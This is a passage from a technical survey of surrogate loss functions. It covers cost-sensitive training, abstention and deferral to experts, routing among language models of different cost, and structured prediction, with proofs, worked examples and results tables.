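| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
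| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in every case, even though the other networks had trained on that loss. It also did so with inverse-frequency weights, at 0.696 against 0.723. For pneumonia, it did better at every epoch (pass through the training data) and in every run. The effect on decisions was smaller, with the score rising by about 6% for pneumonia and by about 2% or less for the other classes in the table.

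### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing the network's task into learning how probable each class is and choosing a prediction given those probabilities. Weighting leads to the right choices, but it can reduce how much the loss falls when the network learns to tell patients apart. They call this a weaker incentive to learn, which in a network trained by gradient descent amounts to a flatter loss surface.

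A two-class example shows the size of the effect. The weights, scaled to average 1, are 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for its absence. Suppose every patient in a group has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the network learns a feature that splits them into two equal groups with chances of 30% and 70%. The split lowers the expected loss by 0.082 without the weights, but by only 0.003 with them. The weighted prediction was already 99% before the split, and afterward it is 97.7% for the lower-risk group and 99.6% for the higher-risk group.

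This example also shows a difficulty with the explanation. With these costs, the right decision is to predict pneumonia for all of these patients, so the feature has no direct use. Decisions depend on telling apart patients on either side of 1%. If the network separates a group at 1% into groups at 0.5% and 1.5%, both losses fall by about 0.001. Autor and colleagues note that weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities. Their account therefore works best if features that the network learns from clear cases also help with doubtful ones. That is plausible for images, but they did not test it.

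Limited capacity can't explain their result. Multiplying a class's probability by 99 and rescaling is the same as adding log 99, about 4.6, to its score before the softmax. A network can do that by changing one bias in its last layer, so the adjusted network belongs to the same hypothesis set as the network trained on the weighted loss. With unlimited data and exact minimization, weighted training would reach a weighted loss no higher than the adjusted network's. The cause must therefore be limited data, imperfect optimization or both.

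The data were limited. Only about 190 of the roughly 64,000 training images (0.3%) showed pneumonia, and weighting gave them 23% of the total weight. By the usual formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted training set was equivalent to about 3,500 equally weighted images. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that unweighted training should then do better even without the adjustment, which it did not. This objection seems weak, because unadjusted probabilities are the wrong predictions for a weighted loss however precise they are.

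### When the model is too simple to estimate the probabilities

Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, reach a different conclusion for small models. They study cases where H contains the best decision rule but not the function that gives the probabilities.

Their main example has two equally common classes and two features. The second feature, x₂, is uniform between 0 and 1. The first, x₁, is normally distributed with mean x₂ for the positive class, mean −x₂ for the negative class, and standard deviation x₂ for both. The log-odds of the positive class are then 2x₁/x₂, which is not linear in the features, but the best decision boundary for any pair of costs is a straight line through the origin. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule predicts the positive class when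 x₁ > −0.80x₂.

Training a linear model with ordinary cross-entropy can't produce this line. The problem is symmetric between the classes, so the best linear score depends only on x₁. Changing the threshold moves the resulting vertical boundary left or right, but the best boundary is slanted. Including the costs in training can tilt the boundary.

The choice of cost-sensitive loss also matters. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that piecewise-linear losses built from the cost matrix, such as the weighted hinge, are H-consistent for distributions where some rule in H makes the best decision at every input. The result requires that the model's outputs can come arbitrarily close to the values that represent the decisions. Their linear models meet this condition by squashing the score into the range from −1 to 1. Within that range the hinge loss is 1 − yu, and as the weights grow it approaches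 twice the 0-1 loss. The minimizability gap vanishes, but the training loss is no longer convex in the weights, so gradient descent may not find the minimum.

Weighted cross-entropy remains convex in the weights of a linear model, but minimizing it doesn't guarantee the best decisions a linear model can make. In a counterexample with four inputs, a linear rule makes every decision correctly, yet the linear model with the lowest weighted cross-entropy gets one input wrong. The mistake adds only about 0.006 to the expected cost, because that input makes up 5% of the data and the right and wrong decisions have fairly similar expected costs there.

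Finocchiaro and colleagues also ran experiments on the synthetic example and on three public data sets, using both linear models and four-layer networks. The table gives average test costs over repeated runs on the full data sets, and lower costs are better. "Adjusted" means ordinary cross-entropy followed by a search for better decision thresholds.

| Data (examples) | Linear: adjusted | Linear: weighted cross-entropy | Linear: piecewise-linear loss | Network: adjusted | Network: weighted cross-entropy | Network: piecewise-linear loss |
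|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (10,000) | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.303 |
| German credit (1,000) | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Student outcomes (4,424) | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 | 0.589 | 0.677 | 0.574 |
| Diabetes (253,680) | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.652 |

On the first three data sets, the piecewise-linear loss beat adjustment for both kinds of model, and its advantage shrank with the larger model, as the theory suggests. On Diabetes, adjustment did better than the piecewise-linear loss with the linear model but much worse with the network, although the network can represent more functions. Something about the training probably caused this reversal, since limited capacity can't explain it.

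The threshold search, which tried random class weights and kept those that did best on validation data, was also imperfect. In the synthetic problem, the best possible rule has an expected cost of 0.30 and the best vertical boundary about 0.35, so some of the difference between 0.391 and 0.304 is probably due to the search. With only 500 examples, the search made the results worse on both three-class problems. Autor and colleagues avoided this by using a formula instead.

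### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Autor and colleagues tested only weighted cross-entropy, while the piecewise-linear losses did best in the other study. The table above shows mixed results for weighted cross-entropy and adjustment. Weighting was better for both models on the synthetic and credit data, adjustment was better for both on the student data, and the diabetes results depend on the model. Weighting was also at a disadvantage on the student data because the cost of an error there depends on both the true and the predicted class, but weighted cross-entropy has only one weight per true class. The 99-to-1 costs in the X-ray study don't have this problem.

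Model capacity probably matters most. If the model can't estimate the probabilities well near the decision threshold, adjusting them afterwards may not recover the best boundary, which is a reason to include the costs in training. A large pretrained network is less likely to have this limitation, and extreme weights on a rare class may do it more harm than good because a few images then dominate training. The study of small models also used far less extreme costs, with the largest five times the smallest.

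An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the 99-to-1 costs and independently varying the number of pneumonia images and the size of the network. If limited data is the cause, the advantage of adjusting afterwards should shrink as the number of pneumonia images grows. If the advantage persists, the flatter loss surface is a likelier explanation.

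## From 2015: Learning when to abstain or defer

A loss matrix can include decisions other than predicting the outcome. For instance, a medical classifier could abstain on unclear cases and leave them for a more expensive test. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a fixed loss of c, the matrix for three classes is as follows.

| Outcome | Decide 1 | Decide 2 | Decide 3 | Abstain |
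|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | c |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | c |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | c |

A prediction of the most likely class is wrong with probability 1 − max p(y). The best decision is to abstain when this probability exceeds c, and otherwise to predict that class. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If a diagnosis has to be at least 80% certain, c is 0.2. With n classes, the most likely one always has probability at least 1/n, so abstaining never helps if c is above 1 − 1/n.

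A model that estimates every class probability can follow Chow's rule through its link, whatever c is. That is more information than the rule needs. The ordinary two-class hinge loss provides too little, because its best output shows only which class is likelier. In 2008, Bartlett and Wegkamp solved this by making the hinge steeper for negative margins:

φ(v) = 1 − av for v < 0, and max(0, 1 − v) for v ≥ 0, where a = (1 − c)/c.

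For c = 0.2, the slope to the left of zero is −4. If +1 has probability p, the expected loss is 1 at output u = 0, (1 − p)/c at u = 1 and p/c at u = −1. One of these three outputs is always a minimizer, because the expected loss is linear between them and doesn't fall as u moves above 1 or below −1. The output 1 is best when p is above 1 − c, −1 is best when p is below c, and 0 is best in between. The link abstains when the output is close to 0.

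### Crammer–Singer as an abstention loss

In *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) extended this approach to more than two classes. They found that the Crammer–Singer loss, which is inconsistent for the 0-1 loss, is consistent for abstention at c = 1/2.

The expected Crammer–Singer loss is 1 if all the scores are equal, and 2(1 − p(y)) if class y leads the others by 1. These values are twice the expected target losses of abstaining and of predicting y, respectively, and no other scores give a lower expected surrogate loss than the best of these. Equal scores are therefore optimal exactly when no class has a probability above 1/2, which is also when abstaining is optimal.

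Only the link has to change. It now picks the highest-scoring class only if that class's score exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and otherwise abstains. The target regret is then at most the surrogate regret divided by 2·min(τ, 1 − τ), so at τ = 1/2 it never exceeds the surrogate regret. At τ = 0 there is no guarantee, because the link abstains only on exact ties, which training rarely produces.

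A separate hinge loss for each class also works at c = 1/2. The score that minimizes a class's expected loss is positive only if the class's probability is above 1/2, so the system abstains when no score is positive.

### Ten outputs instead of 1,023

Both methods need about one score per class. Ramaswamy and colleagues also constructed the binary-encoded predictions surrogate, a loss that needs only log₂ n outputs, rounded up, for n classes. It assigns each class a different pattern of signs. With four classes and two outputs, the losses are as follows.

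| Class | Signs of u₁, u₂ | Loss when this class occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, + | max(0, 1 − min(u₁, u₂)) |
| 2 | +, − | max(0, 1 − min(u₁, −u₂)) |
| 3 | −, + | max(0, 1 − min(−u₁, u₂)) |
| 4 | −, − | max(0, 1 − min(−u₁, −u₂)) |

At (0, 0), the loss is 1 for every class. At (1, 1), the loss is 0 for class 1 and 2 for the others, so the expected loss is 2(1 − p(1)). These values are the same as for Crammer–Singer.

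No other output does better. The argument is the same as for Crammer–Singer, except that the smaller of |u₁| and |u₂| replaces the leading class's gap over the runner-up. The link abstains if either u₁ or u₂ is within 1/2 of zero, and otherwise predicts the class given by their signs.

With 1,024 classes, this loss needs ten outputs, while the 0-1 loss needs 1,023. Ten are enough because abstaining is the best decision for every distribution without a majority class, so all of these distributions can share the all-zero output. Under the 0-1 loss, the best prediction differs among them, and Finocchiaro and colleagues use this to show that the binary-encoded surrogate is inconsistent for the 0-1 loss.

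It is less clear whether ten outputs are necessary. The flat-slice method of Finocchiaro and colleagues showed that three classes require at least two outputs, and the same bound holds for four. The construction uses two outputs in both cases. For more classes, the question appears to be open, and this method can't settle it. If no class has more than half the probability, we can give each class an arrow of length 1 in a plane and arrange the arrows so that they cancel when weighted by the class probabilities. Any other distribution under which the same arrows cancel also gives no class more than half, because the other arrows have to balance that class's arrow. These distributions form a slice, defined by two equations, that stays inside the abstention region. The method therefore can't prove that more than two outputs are necessary, even for 1,024 classes.

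Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2018), in *Consistent algorithms for multiclass classification with an abstain option*, compared the three losses on six public data sets. These are the results for recognizing 26 letters, with errors as a share of all test examples.

| Loss | Outputs | Error, never abstaining | Error, abstaining on 20% | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crammer–Singer | 26 | 4.2% | 1.2% | 2,527 s |
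| One hinge per class | 26 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 635 s |
| Binary-encoded | 5 | 4.6% | 0.6% | 220 s |

Abstaining on a random 20% would have removed only a fifth of the errors, so all three methods were good at finding the doubtful cases. One hinge per class also had the lowest abstention loss at c = 1/2 on five of the six data sets. The binary-encoded loss was the fastest to train on all six, but it did poorly with linear models. Each of its outputs has to separate one arbitrary half of the classes from the other half, which is often too complicated for a linear function.

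### Why the cost has to be at most one half

For costs c below 1/2, Ramaswamy and colleagues adapted all three losses by changing the slopes, as Bartlett and Wegkamp had done. This doesn't work above 1/2 because the ratio (1 − c)/c is then less than 1, so the two-class loss would be steeper to the right of zero than to the left, and therefore not convex.

The decision also becomes harder when c exceeds 1/2. If c is at most 1/2, at most one class can have a probability above 1 − c, so the model only has to check whether any class does. At c = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, two classes exceed it, and the model has to determine which is more likely, as it would under the 0-1 loss.

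This also sets a minimum number of outputs. At c = 0.99, as many as 99 classes can tie with probabilities just over 1%. Predicting any of them is better than abstaining, and by the lower bound for the 0-1 loss, distinguishing them takes at least 98 outputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues left costs above 1/2 for future work, though estimating all the probabilities still works at those costs.

*The Structured Abstain Problem and the Lovász Hinge* (2022) studies the case where each input has several labels and a classifier can abstain on some of them while predicting the rest.

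### An extra class or a separate rejector

Designers of neural classifiers often treat abstaining as an additional class. The model outputs n + 1 scores and abstains when the last one is highest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, show that rewriting the target leads naturally to the surrogate

s(y, u) + (1 − c) s(n + 1, u),

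where s is any ordinary classification loss over the n + 1 classes. In effect, every training example has two labels: its true class, with weight 1, and "abstain", with weight 1 − c. If s is cross-entropy, the best softmax probabilities are p(y)/(2 − c) for each class and (1 − c)/(2 − c) for abstaining. Abstaining has the highest score exactly when 1 − c exceeds every p(y), which is Chow's rule. This works for any cost, and the loss is convex in the scores.

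The alternative is to train two functions, a predictor with n scores and a rejector r that abstains when r(x) is zero or negative. This can help when the model is limited. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives an example in which the inputs fill a disc. On one side of a straight line the two classes are equally likely, and on the other side a second line separates them perfectly. A linear rejector can represent the first line and a linear predictor the second, so together they make the best decision everywhere.

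Three linear scores cannot do this if both classes border the uncertain region. The "abstain" score would have to equal each class's score along the whole first line. The two class scores would then equal each other there, so the boundary between the classes would lie on the first line instead of the second. Abstaining when a linear predictor has low confidence would also fail, because its confidence is lowest near the second line, not throughout the uncertain region.

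### Why many joint losses fail

Training the predictor and rejector together is difficult with more than two classes. A natural joint loss for scores u and rejector output r is

s(y, u) exp(r) + Ψ exp(−r),

where Ψ is a constant that depends on c. Let E be the lowest expected value of s at a given input. The best rejector output is then ½ log(Ψ/E), so the system abstains when E exceeds Ψ. But it should abstain when the chance of error exceeds c, and for many losses E isn't determined by the chance of error. With cross-entropy, E is the entropy of the label distribution, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose c = 0.35.

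| Class probabilities | Chance of error | Best decision | Lowest expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.30 | Predict | 0.82 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.40 | Abstain | 0.67 |

Any Ψ that makes the system abstain in the second case also makes it abstain in the first. With two classes this can't happen, because the larger probability determines the smaller one. Mao and colleagues prove in general that a joint loss of this form has no useful consistency bound unless E is a fixed function of the chance of error.

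They identify three losses that meet the condition, all with drawbacks. The mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the softmax probability of the true class, is hard to optimize. The Lee–Lin–Wahba hinge requires scores that sum to zero, which doesn't fit the usual softmax. A ramp loss on the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score is not convex. Even with the Lee–Lin–Wahba hinge, the joint loss is not convex in the scores and r together, because it multiplies a function of the scores by a function of r.

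Training in two stages avoids the problem. Designers first train the predictor with ordinary cross-entropy, then freeze it and train the rejector on

1[the predictor is wrong] φ(−r) + c φ(r),

where φ can be the logistic loss. If the predictor's chance of error at an input is e, the best rejector output is log(c/e), which is positive exactly when e is below c. For the two distributions in the table, it is 0.15 and −0.13, so both decisions are right. The first term has to count actual mistakes. Putting the predictor's cross-entropy there instead would bring back the original problem.

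Mao and colleagues bound the total regret by a sum with one term for each stage. The bound divides the rejector's surrogate regret by c, the penalty for abstaining, so the guarantee is weaker when c is small. In their experiments on three image datasets, two-stage training consistently did better than the extra-class losses, while joint training did about as well as those losses.

### Deferring to an expert

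In many applications someone else handles the cases that a model declines. The cost of declining then depends on how likely that person, or another model, is to be wrong. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a loss for this problem that adds a "defer" class and, for an expert without a fee, equals

−log q(y) − 1[the expert is right] log q(defer),

where q denotes the softmax probabilities. It is the extra-class formula with c equal to 0 when the expert is right and 1 when the expert is wrong. If the expert is right with probability a at some input, the best q is proportional to p(y) for each class and to a for deferring. The model therefore defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. If the likeliest diagnosis has a probability of 0.7 and a radiologist is right about such patients 80% of the time, the model defers.

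Training requires the expert's answers on the training examples, and the guarantee assumes that the model can represent any function. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues showed that the loss is not realizable H-consistent, meaning that minimizing it over a limited class of models and deferral rules can fail to find a pair that makes no mistakes, even when the class contains one.

For softmax cross-entropy, the proof of this property multiplied error-free scores by a large constant, which drove the loss to zero. Here the same step makes the loss grow. When the expert is right, the loss is −log q(y) − log q(defer). Its minimum is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, reached when both probabilities are 1/2. As the model becomes more confident in either option, the other's probability approaches zero and the loss grows without limit, even though both options are correct.

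Mozannar and colleagues proposed another loss that is realizable H-consistent, but they left open whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense. For abstention, the two-stage losses of Mao and colleagues have both properties. When abstaining has a fixed positive cost, the problem is realizable if some predictor makes no mistakes and never abstains. Minimizing ordinary cross-entropy in the first stage finds such a predictor, and the rejector then learns to accept its answers.

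Deferral is harder, because a limited model may have to specialize. Suppose a small model can learn either arithmetic or geography, and the expert knows only geography. If 60% of the training questions are about geography, a model trained alone may learn geography, and no deferral rule can then get the arithmetic questions right. Training the model and the deferral rule together could teach the model arithmetic and send the geography questions to the expert. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers had found losses by 2024 with three guarantees for a single expert: consistency, realizable H-consistency and H-consistency bounds. A 2025 paper extended all three to several experts, for both joint and two-stage training.

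### Choosing among models of different cost

Those methods train one classifier and treat the experts as fixed. Liu and colleagues train several classifiers along with a router that chooses one for each input. The target loss is the error (0 or 1) plus the cost of the chosen classifier. A classifier with a cost of 0.05 is worth using over a free one if it lowers the chance of error by more than five percentage points.

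Their surrogate weights each classifier's loss by the router's probability of choosing it:

Σ r(t) [hinge loss of classifier t + n/(n − 1) · cost of t], summed over the classifiers t.

The hinge is a rescaled Lee–Lin–Wahba loss whose lowest expected value is n/(n − 1) times the chance of error. This puts errors and costs on the same scale, so the router's best choice for the surrogate is also best for the target. If cross-entropy replaced the hinge, the router would compare entropies instead of error rates.

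If the router chooses among T classifiers directly from the input, the target regret is at most T(n − 1) times the surrogate regret. In a cascade, each classifier in turn either answers or passes the input to the next, and the costs add up. The factor becomes 2^(T−1)·(n − 1), provided that each classifier has all the relevant information from earlier stages. With four classes and three classifiers, the factor is 9 for direct routing and 12 for a cascade. With ten classifiers, it is 30 for direct routing and 1,536 for a cascade. Liu and colleagues prove that the cascade factor can't be improved in general. The worst cases arise when every decision to pass an input on has a probability close to 1/2. If these probabilities are all below 0.1 or above 0.9, the factor for three classifiers falls from 12 to about 3.7.

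In a simulation with 100,000 training examples, the learned routing closely matched the best possible routing. The router needed much more data than the classifiers. Liu and colleagues also trained a router on only 1,000 examples, then improved it using 20,000 unlabelled examples and 1,000 more labelled ones. They used the strongest classifier's predictions as provisional labels, estimated the resulting bias from the labelled examples, and changed a routing decision only when a confidence interval supported the change. This fixed the routing of 10.65% of inputs and made it worse for 1.45%.

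They also tested the method on language models from 2024, which stayed fixed. Small classifiers chose among multiple-choice answers using numerical representations of the question and of each model's response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method chose among Llama models with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters. At costs of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the direct router sent about 9% of questions to the smallest model. That model got about 66% of them right, compared with 49% of all questions, so the router had found some of the easier ones.

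The cascade was less successful. At costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the smallest model answered about 64% of the questions, and its accuracy on them was within four percentage points of its accuracy on all questions. If that overall accuracy was again about 49%, its average target loss on the questions it answered was roughly 0.5. The 70-billion-parameter model got at least 90% of its own questions right, close to its accuracy on all questions, so using it for the smallest model's questions would have given a loss of about 0.2.

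On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Liu and colleagues compared their cascade with three other methods. All of them used Qwen models with 1.5, 32 and 72 billion parameters, with respective costs of 0, 0.05 and 0.06. FrugalGPT and TREACLE train only the routing rule.

| Method | Error rate | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, hinge | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.197 |
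| Joint training, cross-entropy | 0.187 | 0.033 | 0.220 |
| TREACLE | 0.195 | 0.033 | 0.228 |
| FrugalGPT | 0.220 | 0.035 | 0.255 |

The hinge loss did best, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. All four error rates are multiples of 1/123 to the four decimal places that Liu and colleagues report, which suggests that the test set had 123 questions. If so, the hinge loss's advantage over cross-entropy was three questions. Liu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference over ten trials, but if those trials resampled the same questions, as in their other evaluations, the significance test overstates the evidence.

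A simpler policy, always stopping the cascade at the 32-billion-parameter model, might also have beaten all four methods. In a separate experiment on the same data set, that model's classifier was right on 91% of all questions, which would give this policy a total of about 0.14. The consistent loss allows this policy, and minimizing that loss exactly with unlimited data would give a total at least as low. With 123 test questions, however, the 80–10–10 split would have left only about 1,000 for training, probably too few for the router. The loss is also not convex in the router's and classifiers' outputs together, so training may have stopped short of the minimum.

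## From 2016: Sequences, trees and other structured outputs

Structured prediction includes tasks such as assigning a grammatical tag to every word of a sentence, parsing a sentence into a tree, and pairing up the points in two images. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the output. The 0-1 loss penalizes every wrong tagging equally, so designers usually prefer a loss that gives partial credit, such as the share of tags that are wrong. The matrix for such a loss is enormous, but a short formula often gives its entries.

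### Regression on features of the outcome

The regression surrogate of 2013 already exploited such formulas for ranking losses. Ciliberto, Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *A Consistent Regularization Approach for Structured Prediction*, extended the idea to a much wider class of losses, including some with infinitely many outcomes. Up to notation, they write the loss as an inner product,

ℓ(y, t) = c + ⟨a(y), b(t)⟩,

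where a(y) lists features of the outcome, b(t) lists features of the decision, and the inner product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Every finite loss matrix has this form, because a(y) can simply mark which outcome occurred while b(t) lists the losses of decision t.

As in the 2013 method, the model minimizes the squared error ‖u − a(y)‖², so its best output is the average feature list μ = Σ p(y) a(y). The link picks the decision t with the lowest estimated loss, c + ⟨u, b(t)⟩, a step called decoding.

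A short proof shows that small regression errors lead to small target regret. Suppose the link picks t while t\* is the best decision. The target regret is

⟨μ, b(t) − b(t\*)⟩ = ⟨u, b(t) − b(t\*)⟩ + ⟨μ − u, b(t) − b(t\*)⟩.

The first term on the right is at most zero, because t has the lowest estimated loss. The second is at most the length of μ − u times the length of b(t) − b(t\*). If no b(t) is longer than B, the latter is at most 2B. Since the surrogate regret is ‖u − μ‖²,

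target regret ≤ 2B √(surrogate regret),

and by Jensen's inequality the same bound holds for averages over inputs.

For the Hamming loss on three bits, measured here as the share of wrong bits, let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Then

ℓ(y, t) = 1/2 − (1/6) Σ sᵢ(y) sᵢ(t),

because each product is 1 for a correct bit and −1 for a wrong one. The model needs three outputs, the link takes their signs, and 2B is 1/√3. Take the earlier example in which 110, 101 and 011 each have probability 1/3. The average features are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whose signs give the best decision, 111. If the model instead outputs (0.4, 0.2, −0.1), the surrogate regret is 0.21 and the link returns 110. The bound allows a target regret of 0.26, and the actual regret is 0.11. The bound is exact in the worst case. Three outputs just below zero have a surrogate regret of about 1/3, and the resulting decision, 000,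 has a target regret of 1/3.

With kernel ridge regression, designers don't have to write down the features. Its output for a new input is a weighted sum of the training outcomes' features, with weights αᵢ that depend only on the inputs. The link therefore maps this output to the decision t that minimizes Σ αᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, t), which contains the loss but not the features. Ciliberto and colleagues call this the "loss trick" and prove that the method is consistent if the kernel is rich enough. Learning to rank fifteen items, which have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, takes only one weight per training example, but finding the order that minimizes the sum can still be hard.

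### How accurately training must minimize the surrogate

The proof that calibration implies consistency used a number H(ε), the smallest surrogate regret that an output can have if its decision has a target regret of at least ε. As a function of ε, this is the calibration function:

H(ε) = inf { surrogate regret of u under p : target regret of g(u) under p is at least ε }.

The infimum is over all outputs u and label distributions p. With finitely many outcomes and decisions, a surrogate is calibrated when H(ε) is positive for every positive ε. If H(ε) is tiny, training has to minimize the surrogate very accurately before the guarantee applies.

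Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, worked out how H(ε) depends on the number of possible outputs, k. Their surrogate gives each possible output t a score u(t) and trains that score towards minus the loss of t:

s(y, u) = (1/2k) Σ (u(t) + ℓ(y, t))², summed over all k outputs.

Dividing by k keeps the surrogate at a similar scale for any k, so values of H for different k are comparable. For strings of T bits, k = 2^T, which is about a million for 20 bits.

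| Target loss | Scores | H(ε) | H(0.1) for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss on the whole string | One free score per string | ε²/4k | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hamming loss | One free score per string | Between ε²/4k and ε²/2k | 2.4 to 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hamming loss | Each string's score is a sum of scores for its bits | ε²/8T | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

All three methods are consistent, but the first two offer almost no guarantee for long strings. Suppose two strings have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. If both get a score of 0.5, each score is off by only 0.05, but the link may pick the wrong string. The other million scores can all be correct, so the average squared error can still be close to zero. When the scores are sums over bits, an error in one bit's score affects every string, and the surrogate regret is much larger.

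Osokin and colleagues also use H to show that 4D²M²/H(ε)² stochastic gradient steps are enough to reach a target regret of ε. Here D bounds the size of the best solution and M the typical size of the gradients. Each step uses a new example, so the same number of examples is enough. For their surrogate, DM is of order k under the 0-1 loss and (log k)³ under the Hamming loss with sums over bits. The number of steps therefore grows like k⁴ for the 0-1 loss and like a power of T for the Hamming loss. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning with the 0-1 loss is always slow, but a guarantee that requires k⁴ examples is of no practical use when k is a million.

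The bound of Ciliberto and colleagues has the same problem if a(y) just marks the outcome, because B then grows exponentially with the number of bits. For the Hamming loss on 20 bits, B is about 525, and guaranteeing a target regret of 0.1 requires a surrogate regret of about 10⁻⁸. In their 2018 analysis, Nowak-Vila and colleagues used the ±1 features instead, for which B is only 0.11, and the constant in their learning guarantee doesn't depend on the number of bits. Ridge regression makes the same predictions whichever features the proof uses, so the exponential constant was a weakness only of the proof. For the 0-1 loss, the constant in the 2018 analysis is still exponential, at 2^(T/2). The target regret falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4) with n examples if the kernel can represent the average features, and at a rate close to n^(−1/2) if near-ties between decisions are rare.

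### When decoding is hard

These guarantees assume that the link finds the decision with the lowest estimated loss. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2020) describes fast algorithms for sequences and matchings, but the two ranking losses below have none.

| Output | Loss depends on | Decoding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T bits | Each bit | Take signs | T |
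| T tags out of R | Tags and pairs of neighbouring tags | Viterbi algorithm | TR² |
| Matching of T items | Share of wrong partners | Hungarian algorithm | T³ |
| Ranking | Pairwise disagreement | Feedback arc set | NP-hard |
| Ranking | Mean average precision | Quadratic assignment | No fast method known |

The decoder can be approximate if its error is provably small. If the estimated loss of its decision is at most δ above the minimum, the first term in the proof is at most δ instead of zero, so the bound on the target regret rises by δ. A heuristic decoder without such a bound gives no guarantee on the target regret, even if the regression is accurate.

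The link also matters for conditional random fields, probabilistic models often used for tagging. Their training minimizes the log loss of the correct sequence and ignores the target loss, so the link must account for it. A system that returns the most probable string minimizes the expected 0-1 loss. In the three-bit example, it returns one of the three possible strings, although 111 has a lower expected Hamming loss.

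### Max-margin losses

Structured support vector machines bring the target loss into training:

s(y, u) = max over t of [ℓ(y, t) + u(t)] − u(y).

The max-margin loss is zero only if the correct output's score exceeds every other output's score by at least that output's target loss. When the target is the 0-1 loss, the max-margin loss is the Crammer–Singer loss, which fails when no class has a majority. In *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) asked which other targets the max-margin loss works for. They assume that the target loss is symmetric and is zero only for the correct output.

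With more than two outputs, a max-margin loss is consistent only if the task loss ℓ is a distance and, for any three outputs, a single output z lies between each pair. Here z lies between y₁ and y₂ if ℓ(y₁, y₂) = ℓ(y₁, z) + ℓ(z, y₂), and z may be one of the three. To see why consistency is so restrictive, let Q(t) be the set of label distributions for which decision t is best, and let N(u) be the corresponding set for the max-margin loss. A consistent surrogate needs some N(u) to have a corner wherever a Q(t) has one, but the sets N(u) can have corners only where one outcome is certain or two outcomes have probability 1/2 each. With three classes and the 0-1 loss, the sets Q(t) have a corner at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the max-margin loss is inconsistent.

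The distance between star ratings meets this condition, since one of any three ratings lies between the other two. More generally, max-margin losses are consistent for any distance measured along the branches of a tree. They are inconsistent for squared distance, and for the share of wrong tags when there are three or more possible tags. Matchings also fail the condition. With three workers and three jobs, the three matchings that each swap one pair of jobs differ from each other in all three places, so a matching between them would have to differ from each in one and a half places, which is impossible.

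Nowak-Vila and colleagues left open whether their condition is also sufficient. The Hamming loss on three bits, which counts wrong bits, shows that it is not. It satisfies the condition because the bitwise majority of any three strings lies between each pair. Suppose every string has its own score, and let the scores be 0 for 000, 011, 101 and 110, and −1 for the other four. Any two of the first four strings differ in two bits, and the surrogate loss is 2 whichever of them occurs. If only these four can occur and none has a probability above 1/2, no other scores do better. This is because the probability can then be split into pairs of different strings, with equal amounts on both strings in a pair. For each pair y and y′, the surrogate's definition gives s(y, u) + s(y′, u) ≥ 2ℓ(y, y′) = 4 for any scores u, so the average surrogate loss is at least 2. The same scores are therefore optimal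 when 000 has probability 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, and when 011 has 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each. The best decision is 000 in the first case and 011 in the second, so no link can be right in both.

If each string's score is instead the sum of its bits' scores, the max-margin loss splits into one hinge loss per bit and is consistent. Restricting scores this way affected only the strength of the quadratic surrogate's guarantee, but it determines whether the max-margin loss has a guarantee.

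This may explain some experimental results in the 2018 paper by Nowak-Vila and colleagues. They compared the quadratic method with a support vector machine of this bit-by-bit kind on nine data sets with several labels per input. Under the Hamming loss, the quadratic method did better on four, worse on three and equally well on two. It predicted the whole label set correctly more often on eight of the nine, but the support vector machine had been trained for the Hamming loss rather than for exact matches.

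Max-margin losses also work for any distance if every input has an output with a probability of at least 1/2. This is rare when outputs are long. If the most likely tag for each word had a probability of 95%, independently of the other tags, the most likely tagging of a sentence would have a probability above 1/2 for 13 words but not for 14.

The 2020 paper by Nowak-Vila and colleagues analyses a max-min loss that removes this limitation:

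s(y, u) = max over q of [min over t of L(t; q) + Σ q(t) u(t)] − u(y),

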